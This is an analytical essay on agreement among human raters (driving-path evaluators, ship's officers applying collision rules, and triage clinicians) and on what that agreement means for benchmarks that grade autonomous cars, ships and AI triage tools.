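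The other two raters, who were outside the research team, were less consistent. Sun and colleagues found that they had trouble working out from the drawn paths how the car would move, which made it harder to anticipate danger. An appendix to the paper suggests that the instructions, rather than a lack of expertise, may explain the inconsistency. Only one of the three researchers knew the reasoning behind the labels and the full list of 32 dangers. The other two at first gave noisier answers, closer to those of the outsiders. The gap shrank substantially after the team added examples to the instructions showing how to compare the paths, when a possible future danger should count and when to answer "not sure." The team did not have time to train the outsiders similarly, and accepts that they might have become reliable too.

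The kappa of 0.71 therefore measures how well people can learn a particular standard, in this case a cautious one that required raters to count any plausible future danger. Training raters this way makes sense for a benchmark, because everyone needs to apply the same definition. But the result is weak evidence that experienced drivers would agree without training.

Some disagreements were about what was in the scene. For example, raters differed over whether a street was one-way, and some missed a small drift toward traffic cones because they hadn't used the magnifier carefully. Raters also worked fast, taking a median of 4.9 seconds per rating when the team timed ratings of another planner's paths.

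### Waymo's driving scores

The FluidTest scenes come from a Waymo collection of 4,021 short recordings, which Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe in *WOD-E2E*. Human drivers controlled the cars in some recordings and Waymo's software controlled them in others. Sun and colleagues call the recorded path the "expert trajectory," so the expert in some of their scenes was presumably Waymo's software.

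Waymo's raters first find the moment in a recording when the car has to make an important decision. Software generates up to 64 possible paths for the next five seconds, then narrows these by sampling, usually to fewer than 12. The raters choose three, including at least one they consider appropriate, and score each from 0 to 10 on five dimensions: safety, legality, reaction time, whether any braking was necessary, and efficiency.

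Each path starts with 10 points. Raters take off two points for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and one for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. The deductions add up, and raters may take off more when a path has several faults. Read literally, this means a path whose only fault is that it is unsafe gets 8 points, although Xu and colleagues treat 6 as the minimum for a safe and feasible path. A rater who considers 8 too generous for a near miss has to find a second fault, such as a slow reaction, before deducting more, so two raters could easily score the same path differently.

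Xu and colleagues publish no figure for how often their raters disagreed. They call the raters "expert labelers" and "trained human raters" but don't give their occupations. Waymo's page about the data also uses the phrase "expert labelers." The supplement to the conference version, *WOD-E2E* (2026), contains the full scoring rules but no measure of agreement and no information about the raters' backgrounds.

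The supplement checks the raters' scores against a simulator in which other road users react to the car. The path with the best rater score matched the best path by the simulator's measures, such as collisions and progress, 82 percent of the time. A measure based on distance from the recorded path matched the simulator's choice 51 percent of the time. This is good evidence that the scores reflect something real about the driving, but it does not show whether another rater would have given the same scores, particularly on questions a simulator can't settle, such as whether the car braked too cautiously.

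Developers use the ratings to grade new software. If the software's path stays close to a rated path, it receives that path's score. The score falls with distance from the rated path, but never below 4. Sun and colleagues sorted their scenes into ten bands by this score. Even in the highest band, their own labels showed an added danger in 40 percent of cases.

Part of the discrepancy comes from carrying scores over to nearby paths. In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, a path heading for the edge of the road received a 10 because it was close enough to a good left turn. But in two other examples, they objected to a path that Waymo's raters had directly given a 10. On one of these paths, the car fails to yield to a cyclist. On the other, it creeps into an intersection, while the recorded car stays still for the full five seconds. In these cases, two groups of people disagreed about the same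 driving. The examples do not show how common such disagreement is, since Sun and colleagues picked them to show weaknesses in Waymo's scores. The groups also answered different questions, and FluidTest's instructions call for more caution.

### Do experts agree more than other drivers?

If expertise leads to agreement, experts' ratings of the same situation should vary less than other people's. *Influence of Expertise on the Judgment of Controllability* (Galaske, Farid and Bengler) tested this in a BMW driving simulator. The study appears to date from the early 2010s, so it concerns older assistance systems, but its comparison of experts with other drivers is still unusual.

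Controllability is a driver's ability to keep the car safe when an assistance system fails or reaches its limits. An industry code of practice let companies assess it with either ordinary drivers, typically 20, or an expert review, but did not specify how precise the review had to be. Galaske and his coauthors wanted to know whether experts could replace ordinary drivers, which would be especially attractive if a small panel were enough.

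The experts were 19 BMW employees who had taken part in earlier controllability assessments. The comparison group was 33 people from around BMW's development center who had little or no experience with driver assistance. Everyone drove a simulator built from the front half of a BMW 5 Series. In some situations, a steering system malfunctioned and pulled the car steadily to the right. In others, an automated system warned the driver to take over because of an obstacle ahead, and because of oncoming traffic, the driver could avoid a crash only by braking. Each person went through four situations twice and rated each one on a disturbance scale.

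The experts did not agree with each other noticeably more than the other drivers did. The spread of ratings differed between the two groups by a statistically significant amount in only one of the eight comparisons. The experts' median rating was more severe in all eight, but the difference was significant in only three. Repetition affected both groups about equally, although the researchers had expected experts to stick more closely to their first judgment.

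With only 19 experts, the study could have missed a modest difference in spread. All eight comparisons also used the same people, so a few severe experts could have produced much of the trend. Still, Galaske and colleagues are right that these results don't justify a company using fewer experts than ordinary drivers. If the trend toward severity is real, a panel of experts might catch more bad systems, but its verdict would still depend on which experts were chosen.

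### Which scenes and instructions produce agreement?

In a survey of ordinary people, agreement varied from scene to scene even though the question stayed the same. Pohl, Frauendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Oriented Trajectory Ranking from BEV Perception Outputs*, showed 21 participants seven pairs of simple top-down videos and asked which path they preferred in each pair. All 21 rejected a path that hit a car and another that drove over a walkway. But they split 15 to 6 on each of two choices between ending nearer the destination and taking a more direct or simpler route. With that split, two participants picked at random would agree 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if they had chosen by tossing coins.

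In the same survey, seven of the 20 people who answered one question preferred a path that hit a cyclist. Pohl and colleagues suggest that the cyclist was hard to see in the simplified picture, which is much more plausible than seven people accepting the collision.

Trained labelers also agree most when the scene requires little judgment. The *CoLT-Drive* reviewers differed least over objects that clearly blocked the road or clearly didn't matter, and most over hazards in between. Agreement falls when people have to balance a small risk against delay, comfort or a traffic rule, as they do behind the cyclist at the double yellow lines. It also falls when they can't see or don't know something important. For example, some of the Delft specialists imagined a driver ready to take over and others didn't, so they were in effect judging different cars.

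Researchers can therefore raise agreement in several ways, with different effects. A clearer picture or a fuller description removes disagreements that come from unclear scenes rather than from different views about driving. Worked examples in the instructions can bring raters to a common standard, though it may be the standard of whoever wrote the examples. Removing contested scenes raises agreement but leaves the raters' opinions unchanged. When Sun and colleagues trained two versions of a model to imitate their raters, both matched the labels in 72 percent of test scenes. On test scenes where the raters didn't disagree, the two versions scored 93 and 100 percent. A developer who reported only the higher figures would be describing performance on the easy scenes.

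Few of the judges in these studies are known to drive or examine drivers for a living. The Delft specialists study automated vehicles or advise on them, BMW's experts assessed assistance systems, and the most consistent FluidTest raters were researchers on the project itself. Waymo's raters were trained and NVIDIA's had a labeling guide, but that doesn't make them driving instructors. Driving examiners regularly decide whether a stranger's driving is good enough for the road, which is close to what a commonsense test of an automated car would require. None of these studies measured how often two examiners would give the same car the same result.

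## How much do ship's officers disagree about avoiding collisions?

Most participants in studies of ship navigation are professional deck officers, who take turns in charge of a ship's navigation, or pilots, who board ships to guide them through local waters. They all follow the same international regulations for preventing collisions at sea, known as the COLREGs or IRPCS. Studying them is therefore a good way to test whether shared rules and training lead experts to agree. The few results suggest that officers mostly agree about simple encounters, and disagree more when several ships are involved or when a rule depends on a word such as "early."

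### What the rules settle and what they leave open

When two power-driven ships are on crossing courses and risk colliding, the ship that has the other on its starboard (right-hand) side is the give-way vessel and must keep clear. The other ship is the stand-on vessel and must hold its course and speed, so that each officer can predict what the other will do. But a ship overtaking another must keep clear whichever side it comes up on.

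The boundary between crossing and overtaking lies 22.5 degrees abaft the beam, or 112.5 degrees from the bow. Suppose ship B approaches ship A from starboard, close to this line. If B is slightly behind the line, it is overtaking and must keep clear, but if it is slightly ahead, the ships are crossing and A must keep clear because B is on its starboard side. A difference of a degree or two therefore reverses their duties. Rule 13 requires an officer in doubt to assume that their own ship is overtaking, but this doesn't help when an officer is sure and mistaken.

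Several other rules contain no numbers. Rule 16 requires the give-way vessel to take "early and substantial action." Rule 8 calls for action in ample time, and for changes of course or speed large enough for the other ship to notice. Rule 17 lets the stand-on vessel act once it becomes apparent that the give-way vessel is not doing enough. Rule 6 requires a safe speed, at which a ship can avoid a collision and stop within a distance that suits the circumstances. Rule 2 refers to the ordinary practice of seamen, or good seamanship, and allows officers to depart from the rules to avoid immediate danger. *Autonomous ships and the collision avoidance regulations* (Hannaford, Maes and Van Hassel, 2022) lists many of these terms as obstacles for autonomous ships, since software has to act at a particular distance and speed.

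### Twelve officers and three encounters

The most detailed study of how officers apply these rules is Heffernan and O'Mahony's *A comparison study of senior and junior deck officers’ interpretations* (2025). They interviewed six newly qualified deck officers, who would soon stand their first watch alone, and six Master Mariners, who held the highest seagoing qualification and still worked at sea. All 12 had trained at the National Maritime College of Ireland. The researchers described and drew three encounters, and the officers thought aloud about each one.

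The researchers read the transcripts and sorted the responses into three categories. Officers in the first category considered the whole situation and every rule that might apply, and answered confidently. Those in the second made sound decisions but were slower or less sure, or missed part of the situation. Those in the third focused on a single rule or aspect of the situation, or could not decide.

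The first encounter was close to the 22.5-degree boundary, and the researchers deliberately left out the bearings and distances that would have settled which rule applied. Nine of the 12 officers recognized that the ships might be either crossing or overtaking, six of them at once and three after some thought. The other three chose one reading and kept to it, including a Master Mariner who said straight away that vessel B was overtaking and had to keep clear. The new officers did about as well as the Master Mariners.

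Assuming that ship B is overtaking ship A is more dangerous aboard A than aboard B. B's officer, on that assumption, will keep clear, as Rule 13 requires in cases of doubt. But A's officer will hold course and wait for B to move, while B's officer may be waiting for A.

Experience mattered more in the second encounter, which came from a real collision between a container ship and a bulk carrier. Ship X had a fishing fleet nearby, ship Y crossing and another ship oncoming, and the officers had to decide what X should do. All six Master Mariners made sound decisions. Only two of the new officers assessed the situation correctly and chose a suitable action. Two others found it very hard to apply the rules to so many vessels and said that in real life they would call the captain, which is itself a sensible decision.

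The officers who answered well still chose different maneuvers. One new officer would have turned boldly to starboard to avoid the fishing boats, trusting Y to adapt. One Master Mariner would have slowed down and let Y cross ahead, keeping the option of turning to starboard. Another would have turned a full circle to starboard. All three maneuvers may belong to the acceptable set, meaning all the actions that raters consider reasonable in a case. But Heffernan and O'Mahony did not ask the officers to judge each other's maneuvers, so their study can't show how much the officers' acceptable sets overlapped.

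In the third encounter, also from a real accident, the officers disagreed about which vessel had to move. A bulk carrier collided with a pilot cutter, a boat that carries pilots to and from ships. The Dutch Safety Board investigated and concluded that the bulk carrier was restricted in its ability to maneuver because it was transferring people, although it was not showing the lights and shapes that signal this status. Other power-driven vessels must keep clear of a vessel restricted in this way. Only two officers, both Master Mariners, noticed that the status might apply. Six others made sound decisions but missed this key point, and most of them were unsure of their answers. The remaining four, three of them new officers, were in the third category. One new officer said the bulk carrier should have given way to the cutter.

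The fourth was a Master Mariner who was certain that the bulk carrier could not have restricted status without the proper signals. The officer knew which signals the rules required but disagreed with the investigators about whether the status depends on them. The study treats the investigators' reading as correct, so its results for this encounter partly measure agreement with one official body. After reading the investigators' findings, another experienced officer said they had known "instinctively" that the cutter should not have been there. Officers can therefore agree about a maneuver even if they disagree about the rule that justifies it or don't know the rule.

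Heffernan and O'Mahony chose graduates of one college so that differences in training would not distort the comparison. This suited their purpose, but it removed a likely source of disagreement, and a crew drawn from several countries might differ more. They also measured the quality of each officer's reasoning rather than how much the officers agreed with one another. Their categories depended partly on confidence, which they inferred from cues such as tone of voice and how long an officer took to answer, and they report no check on whether another researcher would have sorted the interviews the same way.

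### How fast is a safe speed?

Rule 6 lists factors that an officer must consider in choosing a safe speed, including visibility, traffic, wind and how well the ship maneuvers, but doesn't say how to combine them. Dreyer, in *Safe Vessel Operations* (2023), interviewed two fast-ferry captains and six pilots in Norway about how they combine these factors. Seven of the eight had at least 21 years of experience at sea.

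The interviewees mostly described a safe speed as one at which they felt in control of the ship, which depends on the person as well as the ship. In a composite passage that Dreyer wrote to capture their views, one navigator might proceed at 10 knots and another at 5 in the same situation, and both speeds would be safe. These speeds are illustrative and don't measure how much navigators differ. If the view is correct, a test that compares an autonomous ship's speed with one navigator's choice could fail the ship for going at a speed that another navigator would choose.

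Some of the variation comes from differences between ships. The interviewees thought visibility of 900 meters was fine for a ship 100 meters long but less so for one of 300 meters. The ferry captains would stay at full speed with rocks five meters away because their vessels are so maneuverable. The pilots, who handle many kinds of ship, cared more about whether there was room for a U-turn. The interviewees also thought that slower was not always safer, since wind pushes a slow ship further off course and some ships are hard to steer below the 5-knot limit in certain Norwegian ports. Raters who know only a ship's speed and the weather may therefore disagree because they are picturing different ships, much as the Delft specialists imagined different people inside the automated car.

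The navigators also differed from legal scholars, who generally treat visibility as the most important factor. The navigators said they would keep their normal speed through fog in open water with no other traffic, relying on radar. Dreyer's earlier analysis of ship movements likewise found that ships did not slow down significantly in poor visibility. Software trained on recorded voyages would probably run ships faster in fog than software based on the legal commentaries.

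But recorded speeds don't only reflect what navigators consider sensible. Some interviewees said that they were under pressure from passenger schedules to go faster than they thought safe, and that slowing down could mean paperwork or repercussions.

### Should the rules contain numbers?

If officers can't agree on what "early" means, regulators could write a distance into the rule. Hannaford and colleagues asked 223 licensed deck officers about this option as part of a survey on autonomous ships with nobody aboard. The group included every rank from third mate to captain, as well as pilots, and nearly half had at least 15 years of experience with the COLREGs. For each of 18 questions, the officers judged whether the existing rule or an amended version would better preserve safety, or whether the two were equal.

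| Proposed change | Keep existing rule | Amend | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define when to depart from the rules: ships due to pass within 0.5 nautical miles in 6 minutes | 79.8% | 15.2% | 4.9% |
| Define a large change of course: at least 15 degrees | 93.3% | 5.8% | 0.9% |
| Define a safe passing distance: at least 0.5 nautical miles | 87.9% | 8.5% | 3.6% |
| Define early action: at 1 nautical mile in restricted waters, 2 in open waters | 83.4% | 12.6% | 4.0% |
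| Allow "non-physical" sight and hearing for lookout | 56.1% | 30.9% | 13.0% |
| Allow sensors to hear fog signals | 39.9% | 40.8% | 19.3% |

Nearly all the officers rejected fixed numbers. Many commented that the right distance depends on the ship, the weather and the traffic, and that a fixed number would be dangerous. They disagreed much more about whether sensors could replace human eyes and ears.

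Even if most officers oppose a numerical standard, they may still act at different distances. *Rules Required for Operating Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (Miyoshi, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 130 seafarers, including 20 pilots and 98 serving captains or chief officers. Of these, 43.8 percent said Rule 8 needed a numerical standard for "in ample time," and 56.2 percent said it did not. Those in favor suggested distances including 6, 8 and 12 miles, and none suggested 2 miles or less. Those officers would presumably have voted against defining early action as action at 1 or 2 miles, because they would consider it far too late.

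The two surveys also differ in how many officers wanted a number, partly because their questions differed. Miyoshi and colleagues asked whether any standard was necessary, while Hannaford and colleagues offered particular figures, which an officer could reject without opposing numbers in principle. The comments suggest that many officers did oppose numbers in principle, but we can't tell from the votes alone which objection an officer had.

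The seafarers in the Kobe University survey were even more evenly split about emergencies. Asked whether autonomous ships should be allowed to make every effort to avoid a collision in a critical situation, regardless of the regulations, 53.1 percent said yes and 46.9 percent said no. Supporters mostly saw no need to treat autonomous ships differently from others. The most common objection was that machines can respond only to situations they have met before. Rule 2 of the COLREGs already permits departures from the rules to avoid immediate danger, but only 48.5 percent recognized this principle as part of the COLREGs. The phrase "regardless of regulations" may have put some respondents off, since it is broader than the rule.

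There was more agreement about good seamanship, which 73.8 percent wanted to require of autonomous ships. People can agree to require it without agreeing on what it involves, and Miyoshi and colleagues call for a definitive explanation of the term.

Answers also varied by employer and nationality. The survey asked whether widespread use of autonomous ships would require changes to the rules for poor visibility. At one shipping company, 12.8 percent of the 47 Japanese respondents said yes, compared with 68.6 percent of the 35 non-Japanese respondents. The paper does not explain the gap, which might come from training, rank or how people understood the question. The paper's table shows that 65.4 percent of all respondents did not want a revision, although its discussion says that most did.

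Both surveys covered policy for ships that most respondents had probably never met at sea. The results show that officers disagree about what the rules should require of such ships. This disagreement is weaker evidence of how the same officers would judge a particular maneuver.

### When the courts read the rules differently

When officers disagree about a rule, a lawyer cannot always tell them who is right. A collision near Jebel Ali, in the United Arab Emirates, is an example. On the night of February 11, 2015, the container ship Ever Smart was leaving the port along a narrow channel. The tanker Alexandra 1 was waiting outside for a pilot, moving at about two knots on a varying course. The ships were in sight of each other for about 23 minutes, and the bearing between them barely changed, which is a standard sign that two ships will collide. They collided just outside the channel.

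Alexandra 1 had Ever Smart on its starboard side, so it had to give way if the crossing rules applied. The High Court held that they did not, because a ship preparing to enter a narrow channel came under different rules and because a ship had to be on a steady course to be the give-way vessel. The Court of Appeal agreed on both points. The UK Supreme Court's *Evergreen Marine (UK) Limited (Appellant) v Nautical Challenge Ltd (Respondent)* (2021) unanimously reversed both rulings. It held that a steady bearing was enough for the crossing rules to apply, partly because an officer can check a bearing with a compass but may not be able to see another ship's course change. It also held that Alexandra 1 was waiting to enter the channel and had not begun its final approach, so those rules still applied.

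Alexandra 1's side had argued that good seamanship could guide the ships if the crossing rules did not. The UK Supreme Court answered that it is safer for both ships to know which must keep clear than for each to take some unspecified seamanlike action without knowing what the other will do. The same argument applies to an autonomous ship that relies on its own idea of good seamanship, because its maneuver may be sensible but still surprise the officer on the other ship.

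The disagreement in this case was among judges. Nautical assessors advised all three courts on navigation and seamanship, but the judges interpreted the regulations, so the case does not show how captains would have divided. It does show that agreement among experts can be overturned. Teare (2022), the High Court judge whose decision the Supreme Court had reversed, called the earlier view "the conventional (but now mistaken) wisdom." At the original trial, neither side had disputed that the give-way vessel needed a settled course. An answer key written in 2018 could have followed the two lower courts and been wrong by 2021.

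The new reading had less effect on how liability was divided. The first judgment held Ever Smart 80 percent liable and Alexandra 1 liable for the rest. After the rehearing, Ever Smart's share was still 70 percent because it had failed to keep a lookout despite a warning from its pilot, as EGA Legal (2022) reports in its note on *Nautical Challenge Ltd v Evergreen Marine (UK) Ltd*. An officer or software that classified the encounter correctly would still have had to watch the other ship.

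### Officers judging a system's maneuvers

There is very little direct evidence of how much mariners agree about an autonomous system's maneuvers. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (Jose, Madsen and colleagues, 2026) provides a little, although it was designed to study whether explanations help a person supervise collision-avoidance software. Its four participants held, or had held, management-level deck officer certificates.

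Each officer watched four simulated encounters, two with one other ship and two with several, in which software steered an eight-meter boat. The screen showed the software's proposed maneuver, an alternative and a short reason for preferring the proposal. The officers could pause and rewind before accepting or declining the maneuver.

| Trial | Accept | Decline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 |
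| 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 |

On average, a pair of officers gave the same verdict 75 percent of the time, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.33. But these figures come from only 16 verdicts. If one verdict had been different, kappa could have been as low as 0.04 or as high as 0.71, so the study cannot show whether agreement was good or poor.

The verdicts are also hard to interpret. The three officers who declined in the third trial, where two ships approached head-on, wanted to contact the other vessels and then make a maneuver that broke a COLREG rule. They may have thought the software's proposal was unsafe, or acceptable but worse than an arrangement agreed by radio, and an accept-or-decline verdict does not distinguish the two. The explanations may also have influenced the officers, and the display lacked the radar plotting and live camera pictures that they might normally use.

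Officers may also disagree about slowing down. One participating officer saw little need for the software to offer slower speeds as alternatives, because ships rarely slow down to avoid each other unless they have to. In Heffernan and O'Mahony's fishing-fleet encounter, a Master Mariner described taking some speed off as "an answer to everything there." The two were judging very different vessels and situations, so they might agree if they saw the same encounter. To find out, many officers would have to judge the same maneuvers and say separately whether each one was acceptable and whether they would have done something else.

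## How much do clinicians disagree about triage?

Triage means sorting patients by urgency when they arrive at an emergency department, so that the sickest see a doctor first. A triage nurse usually follows a protocol whose questions lead to one of a few urgency levels, whereas a deck officer has to decide what counts as "early" action. Clinicians who share a protocol often agree well, though published kappa values range from 0.25 to 0.95.

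The Emergency Severity Index, or ESI, is the most widely used triage scale in the United States. It has five levels, and level 1 is the most urgent. Jordi, Grossmann and colleagues (2015), in *Nurses’ accuracy and self-perceived ability using the Emergency Severity Index triage tool*, describe the four questions of its fourth version:

1. Does the patient need an immediate life-saving intervention? If so, the patient is level 1.
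2. Is it unsafe for the patient to wait, for example because of confusion, severe pain or a high-risk condition? If so, the patient is level 2.
3. How many resources will the patient need? None means level 5 and one means level 4. For two or more, the nurse goes on to the last question.
4. Are the vital signs normal? If so, the patient is level 3. If not, the nurse must consider level 2.

*Validity and Reliability of Emergency Severity Index and Conventional Three-Tier Triage System* (Lim, Ab Wahab and Kueh, 2020) counts blood tests, scans and intravenous fluids as resources, but not pills or crutches. Suppose a man with moderate stomach pain can safely wait. A nurse who expects the doctor to order blood tests and a scan will put him at level 3 if his vital signs are normal, while a nurse who expects only blood tests will put him at level 4. The nurses may agree completely about how ill he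 is and differ only about what they expect the doctor to order.

### Agreement under a shared protocol

Jordi and colleagues gave 69 triage nurses at four Swiss hospitals 30 written cases from the ESI handbook, translated into German. Each nurse had received three or four hours of ESI training and could consult a printed copy of the protocol. Agreement among the nurses, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.78.

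Swedish ambulance nurses agreed less in a similar test. In *An inter-rater reliability study of a modified version of SATS*, Deshayes, Andersson Hagiwara and colleagues (2026) asked 34 of them to triage 30 written cases using their region's version of the four-level South African Triage Scale. Alpha was 0.60, and the nurses' ratings covered all four levels in nine of the cases. When the researchers reduced the scale to high or low urgency, alpha fell to 0.47.

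In *Inter-rater agreement of the triagesystem RETTS-HEV*, Nissen, Kirkegaard and colleagues (2013) had two nurses independently assess each of 146 real patients at the same time in a Danish emergency department. Fleiss' kappa was 0.60 overall and 0.83 for patients needing immediate attention. The second estimate is close to useless because its confidence interval ran from 0.18 to 1.47, and kappa cannot exceed 1.

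The highest agreement comes from Bonn, where nurses use the Manchester Triage System. The system has 50 flowcharts for complaints such as abdominal pain in an adult, and the patient's symptoms on the chart determine one of five urgency levels. *The German Version of the Manchester Triage System and Its Quality Criteria* (Gräff, Goldschmidt and colleagues, 2014) compared the levels nurses assigned to 167 patients with those of one expert who assessed the same patients independently. The nurses and the expert chose the same level for 97 percent of patients (weighted kappa 0.954).

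*Are Pediatric Triage Systems Reliable in the Emergency Department?* (Ebrahimi, Mirhaghi and colleagues, 2020) pooled 13 studies of children's triage. Average weighted kappa ranged from 0.25 for the Australasian Triage Scale to 0.81 for the Emergency Severity Index. Agreement also varied with the pairing of raters. It was lowest between nurses and experts, at 0.659 in the paper's results, although its discussion gives the lowest figure as 0.671. It was highest between physicians and experts, at 0.840, but that figure comes from one study. Ebrahimi and colleagues suspect that the experts who run such studies choose physicians much like themselves.

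### What raises the figures

Lim and colleagues printed every pair of ratings from their study at a Malaysian hospital, so it is possible to see how much the statistic matters. Junior paramedics assigned ESI levels to 262 walk-in patients, and senior paramedics then assigned their own. They chose the same level for 217 patients and were one level apart for the other 45. Those ratings give a plain kappa of 0.75, a linear weighted kappa of 0.82 and a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.89. (The paper labels its figure of 0.75 "weighted," but it is the plain one.)

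Weighted kappa counts a one-level difference as partial agreement. But for 12 of the 45 patients, one paramedic chose level 2 and the other chose level 3, a difference that can decide whether a patient waits. Ebrahimi and colleagues prefer unweighted kappa because a one-level error may endanger a critically ill patient.

Alpha also depends on the mix of cases, and is higher when the cases are divided evenly among the levels. The handbook's 30 cases are spread almost evenly over the five levels, with six at level 1. The senior Malaysian paramedics put only four of 262 patients at level 1 and three-quarters at levels 3 and 4. By a rough calculation that treats the levels as evenly spaced numbers, disagreements as large as the Swiss nurses' would give an alpha of about 0.5 with the Malaysian mix, instead of 0.78.

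Written cases can also raise agreement by giving every rater the same facts. A nurse at a triage desk has to decide what to ask, and may not notice that a patient is struggling to breathe. The senior paramedics in Malaysia read the juniors' notes and never saw the patients, so they also missed anything the juniors had missed.

But the evidence for this effect is mixed. Ebrahimi and colleagues found average weighted kappas of 0.740 for written cases and 0.709 for real patients, a difference well within the uncertainty. *Reliability and validity of Chengdu pediatric emergency triage criteria* found higher agreement between nurses and experts for children they saw in person, with a kappa of 0.82, than for old records, where it was 0.63 for one nurse and 0.73 for another. Records may leave out signs that are obvious in person. But the experts put 237 of the 252 children they saw at the least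 urgent level, so the higher kappa depends heavily on the other 15.

Shared training probably explains part of the Bonn result. New staff there took a several-day course, software guided them through the flowcharts, and the hospital audited its triage three times a year. The expert was an instructor in the same system. The kappa of 0.954 is therefore mainly evidence that the nurses had learned to apply the flowcharts as an instructor would. The Danish nurses received no new training for their study, but they used a different scale in a different hospital, so the gap between 0.60 and 0.954 can't be attributed to training alone.

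### Agreeing on the wrong level

The Swiss nurses agreed with each other much more than they agreed with the handbook. Only 59.6 percent of their ratings matched its answers, while 26.8 percent were not urgent enough and 13.6 percent were too urgent. Even so, 78 percent of the nurses felt confident or very confident in their ratings of the written cases, and 85.5 percent felt that way about their daily work.

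They did worst on the sickest patients, giving the right level in 42.8 percent of ratings for the level 1 cases. For one of these cases, a patient with chronic lung disease, a fever and shortness of breath, only one nurse out of 69 chose level 1.

Alpha doesn't detect this kind of error, because it only compares the nurses with each other. If all 69 had put every level 1 patient at level 2, they would have agreed perfectly on those patients. The results for each hospital show that agreement had little to do with accuracy.

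| Hospital | Alpha among its nurses | Correct, all cases | Correct, level 1 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.78 | 63.3% | 53.6% |
| B | 0.80 | 58.5% | 14.1% |
| C | 0.79 | 58.0% | 52.1% |
| D | 0.84 | 61.0% | 35.0% |

Hospital B's nurses agreed with each other about as much as nurses at the other hospitals did, but they recognized only one in seven of the level 1 cases. Jordi and colleagues point out that hospitals A and C, which did best on these cases, held regular refresher training. A and C were also the two large hospitals, which may see more critically ill patients. The smaller hospitals did better on level 5 cases, averaging about 81 percent correct compared with about 54 percent at the large ones. Neither years of emergency nursing nor a postgraduate qualification made a significant difference to accuracy.

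"Correct" here means the answer chosen by the handbook's writers. When 68 of 69 trained nurses choose a different answer, the case description or the handbook's answer may be wrong. Jordi and colleagues also doubt that written cases are the best test of triage skill.

Patient outcomes are also an imperfect check on triage. Gräff and colleagues note that there is no gold standard for urgency, so they compared the triage levels of 45,469 patients in Bonn with what happened to them later. The hospital admitted every patient at the most urgent level and sent home 91 percent of those at the least urgent. The levels predicted admission to intensive care well, but deaths within 30 days much less well. Five patients at the least urgent level died in the hospital, four in a liver coma and one of cancer. None died within ten days of triage, so a nurse could have been right that these patients could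 wait two hours for a doctor.

### AI triage compared with clinicians

Researchers who test AI triage mostly take a clinician's level as the ground truth. In *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (2026), seven language models assigned ESI levels to 39,375 patients of a hospital in Thessaloniki, Greece. The reference was the level that one of 25 emergency physicians had chosen at the time, after asking a senior colleague if unsure. The best models, DeepSeek v3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, matched it for 61.7 percent of patients, with a quadratic weighted kappa of about 0.47. How good that is depends on how often two of the physicians would have chosen the same level. If they would have agreed on only 65 percent of patients, for example, the models did well. The data can't show how often they would have agreed, because only one physician's level was recorded for each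 patient.

*Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* (2026) compares nurses' and physicians' triage of about 1,500 children. The nurses chose the same ESI level as the physicians for only 53.1 percent of the children (kappa 0.42). ChatGPT 4o matched the physicians for 76.1 percent (kappa 0.69) and Grok 3 for 47.0 percent (kappa 0.31). ChatGPT therefore agreed with the physicians more often than the nurses did, but this does not show that it was better at triage, because the study counted the physicians' answers as correct by definition. If the researchers had used the nurses' answers instead, the physicians would have scored 53.1 percent.

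*Performance of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek for non-critical triage support* (2025) used nurses' triage levels as its reference. To check them, two emergency physicians with more than ten years of experience each reviewed 50 of the cases, and a third settled their differences. The researchers then compared this consensus with the nurses' levels. Adjudication gives one answer per case, but how often the first two physicians disagreed is just as useful for judging a model, since it indicates how closely any newcomer could be expected to match them. *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* (Wong and Wong, 2026) used two references for its Hong Kong system, an expert consensus and the severity later apparent from patients' outcomes.

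Accepting more than one answer changes the scores noticeably. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (2026) tested ChatGPT-5.5 on questions about breathing problems. The model gave exactly the reference level in 77.3 percent of responses, and its score rose to 88.7 percent when counting other answers the researchers had deemed acceptable in advance. Its weighted kappa was 0.92. A developer could quote any of these numbers, and a reader who saw only the kappa might not guess that more than a fifth of the responses missed the reference level.

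Error rates are also hard to interpret without a human comparison. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), which used 60 cases written by clinicians, OpenAI's consumer health tool rated 52 percent of emergencies too low. The Swiss nurses rated a similar share of level 1 cases too low, 57 percent, but their errors would have had very different consequences. A nurse who chooses level 2 keeps the patient in the emergency department, while ChatGPT Health told some patients in danger of respiratory failure to get an evaluation within 24 to 48 hours. Studies also define undertriage differently. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* (2026), a review, found undertriage rates from 2 to 17 percent, and suggests that the lowest may be low because that study counted only errors that could cause harm.

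### Mass-casualty triage

After a bombing or a building collapse, medics may have to choose which casualties to treat first, while others may die waiting. None of the agreement figures above comes from such a scene, so we can't tell from them whether clinicians agree less in these conditions. Agreement might not fall, since mass-casualty categories are simple and many injuries are obvious. But it might fall because a medic with one stretcher and two casualties has to weigh one person's chances against the other's, which nurses using the ESI never have to do.

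The most prominent test of machines in this setting avoids the question by fixing the answers in advance. The DARPA Triage Challenge is a three-year competition run by the Pentagon's research agency, in which drones and ground robots find and assess casualties. Violante (2026), in *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot*, reports that RoboScout, a team from the University of Maryland, won the $1.5 million prize. (In the Moment, a separate DARPA program, is concerned with decisions on which trusted experts differ.)

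The casualties are actors and manikins with simulated injuries, and DARPA's *Systems Competition Rules* (2026) define the correct category for each combination of signs. For example, a casualty has a severe hemorrhage if blood is squirting, oozing or pooling, or is on at least four regions of the body. Breathing faster than 35 times a minute counts as respiratory distress.

Definitions like these let any two judges reach the same answer, but a medic might not accept it. Under the rules, a casualty is unresponsive if both movement and speech are absent, has "abnormal alertness" if both are abnormal, and has normal alertness otherwise. Read literally, the rules assign normal alertness to someone who lies completely still and groans without answering, because movement is absent but speech is only abnormal. That casualty would get the third of four evacuation priorities. A casualty who can stand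 gets the lowest evacuation priority, even with blood on four regions of the body, but the same signs put that person in an urgent category for initial treatment.

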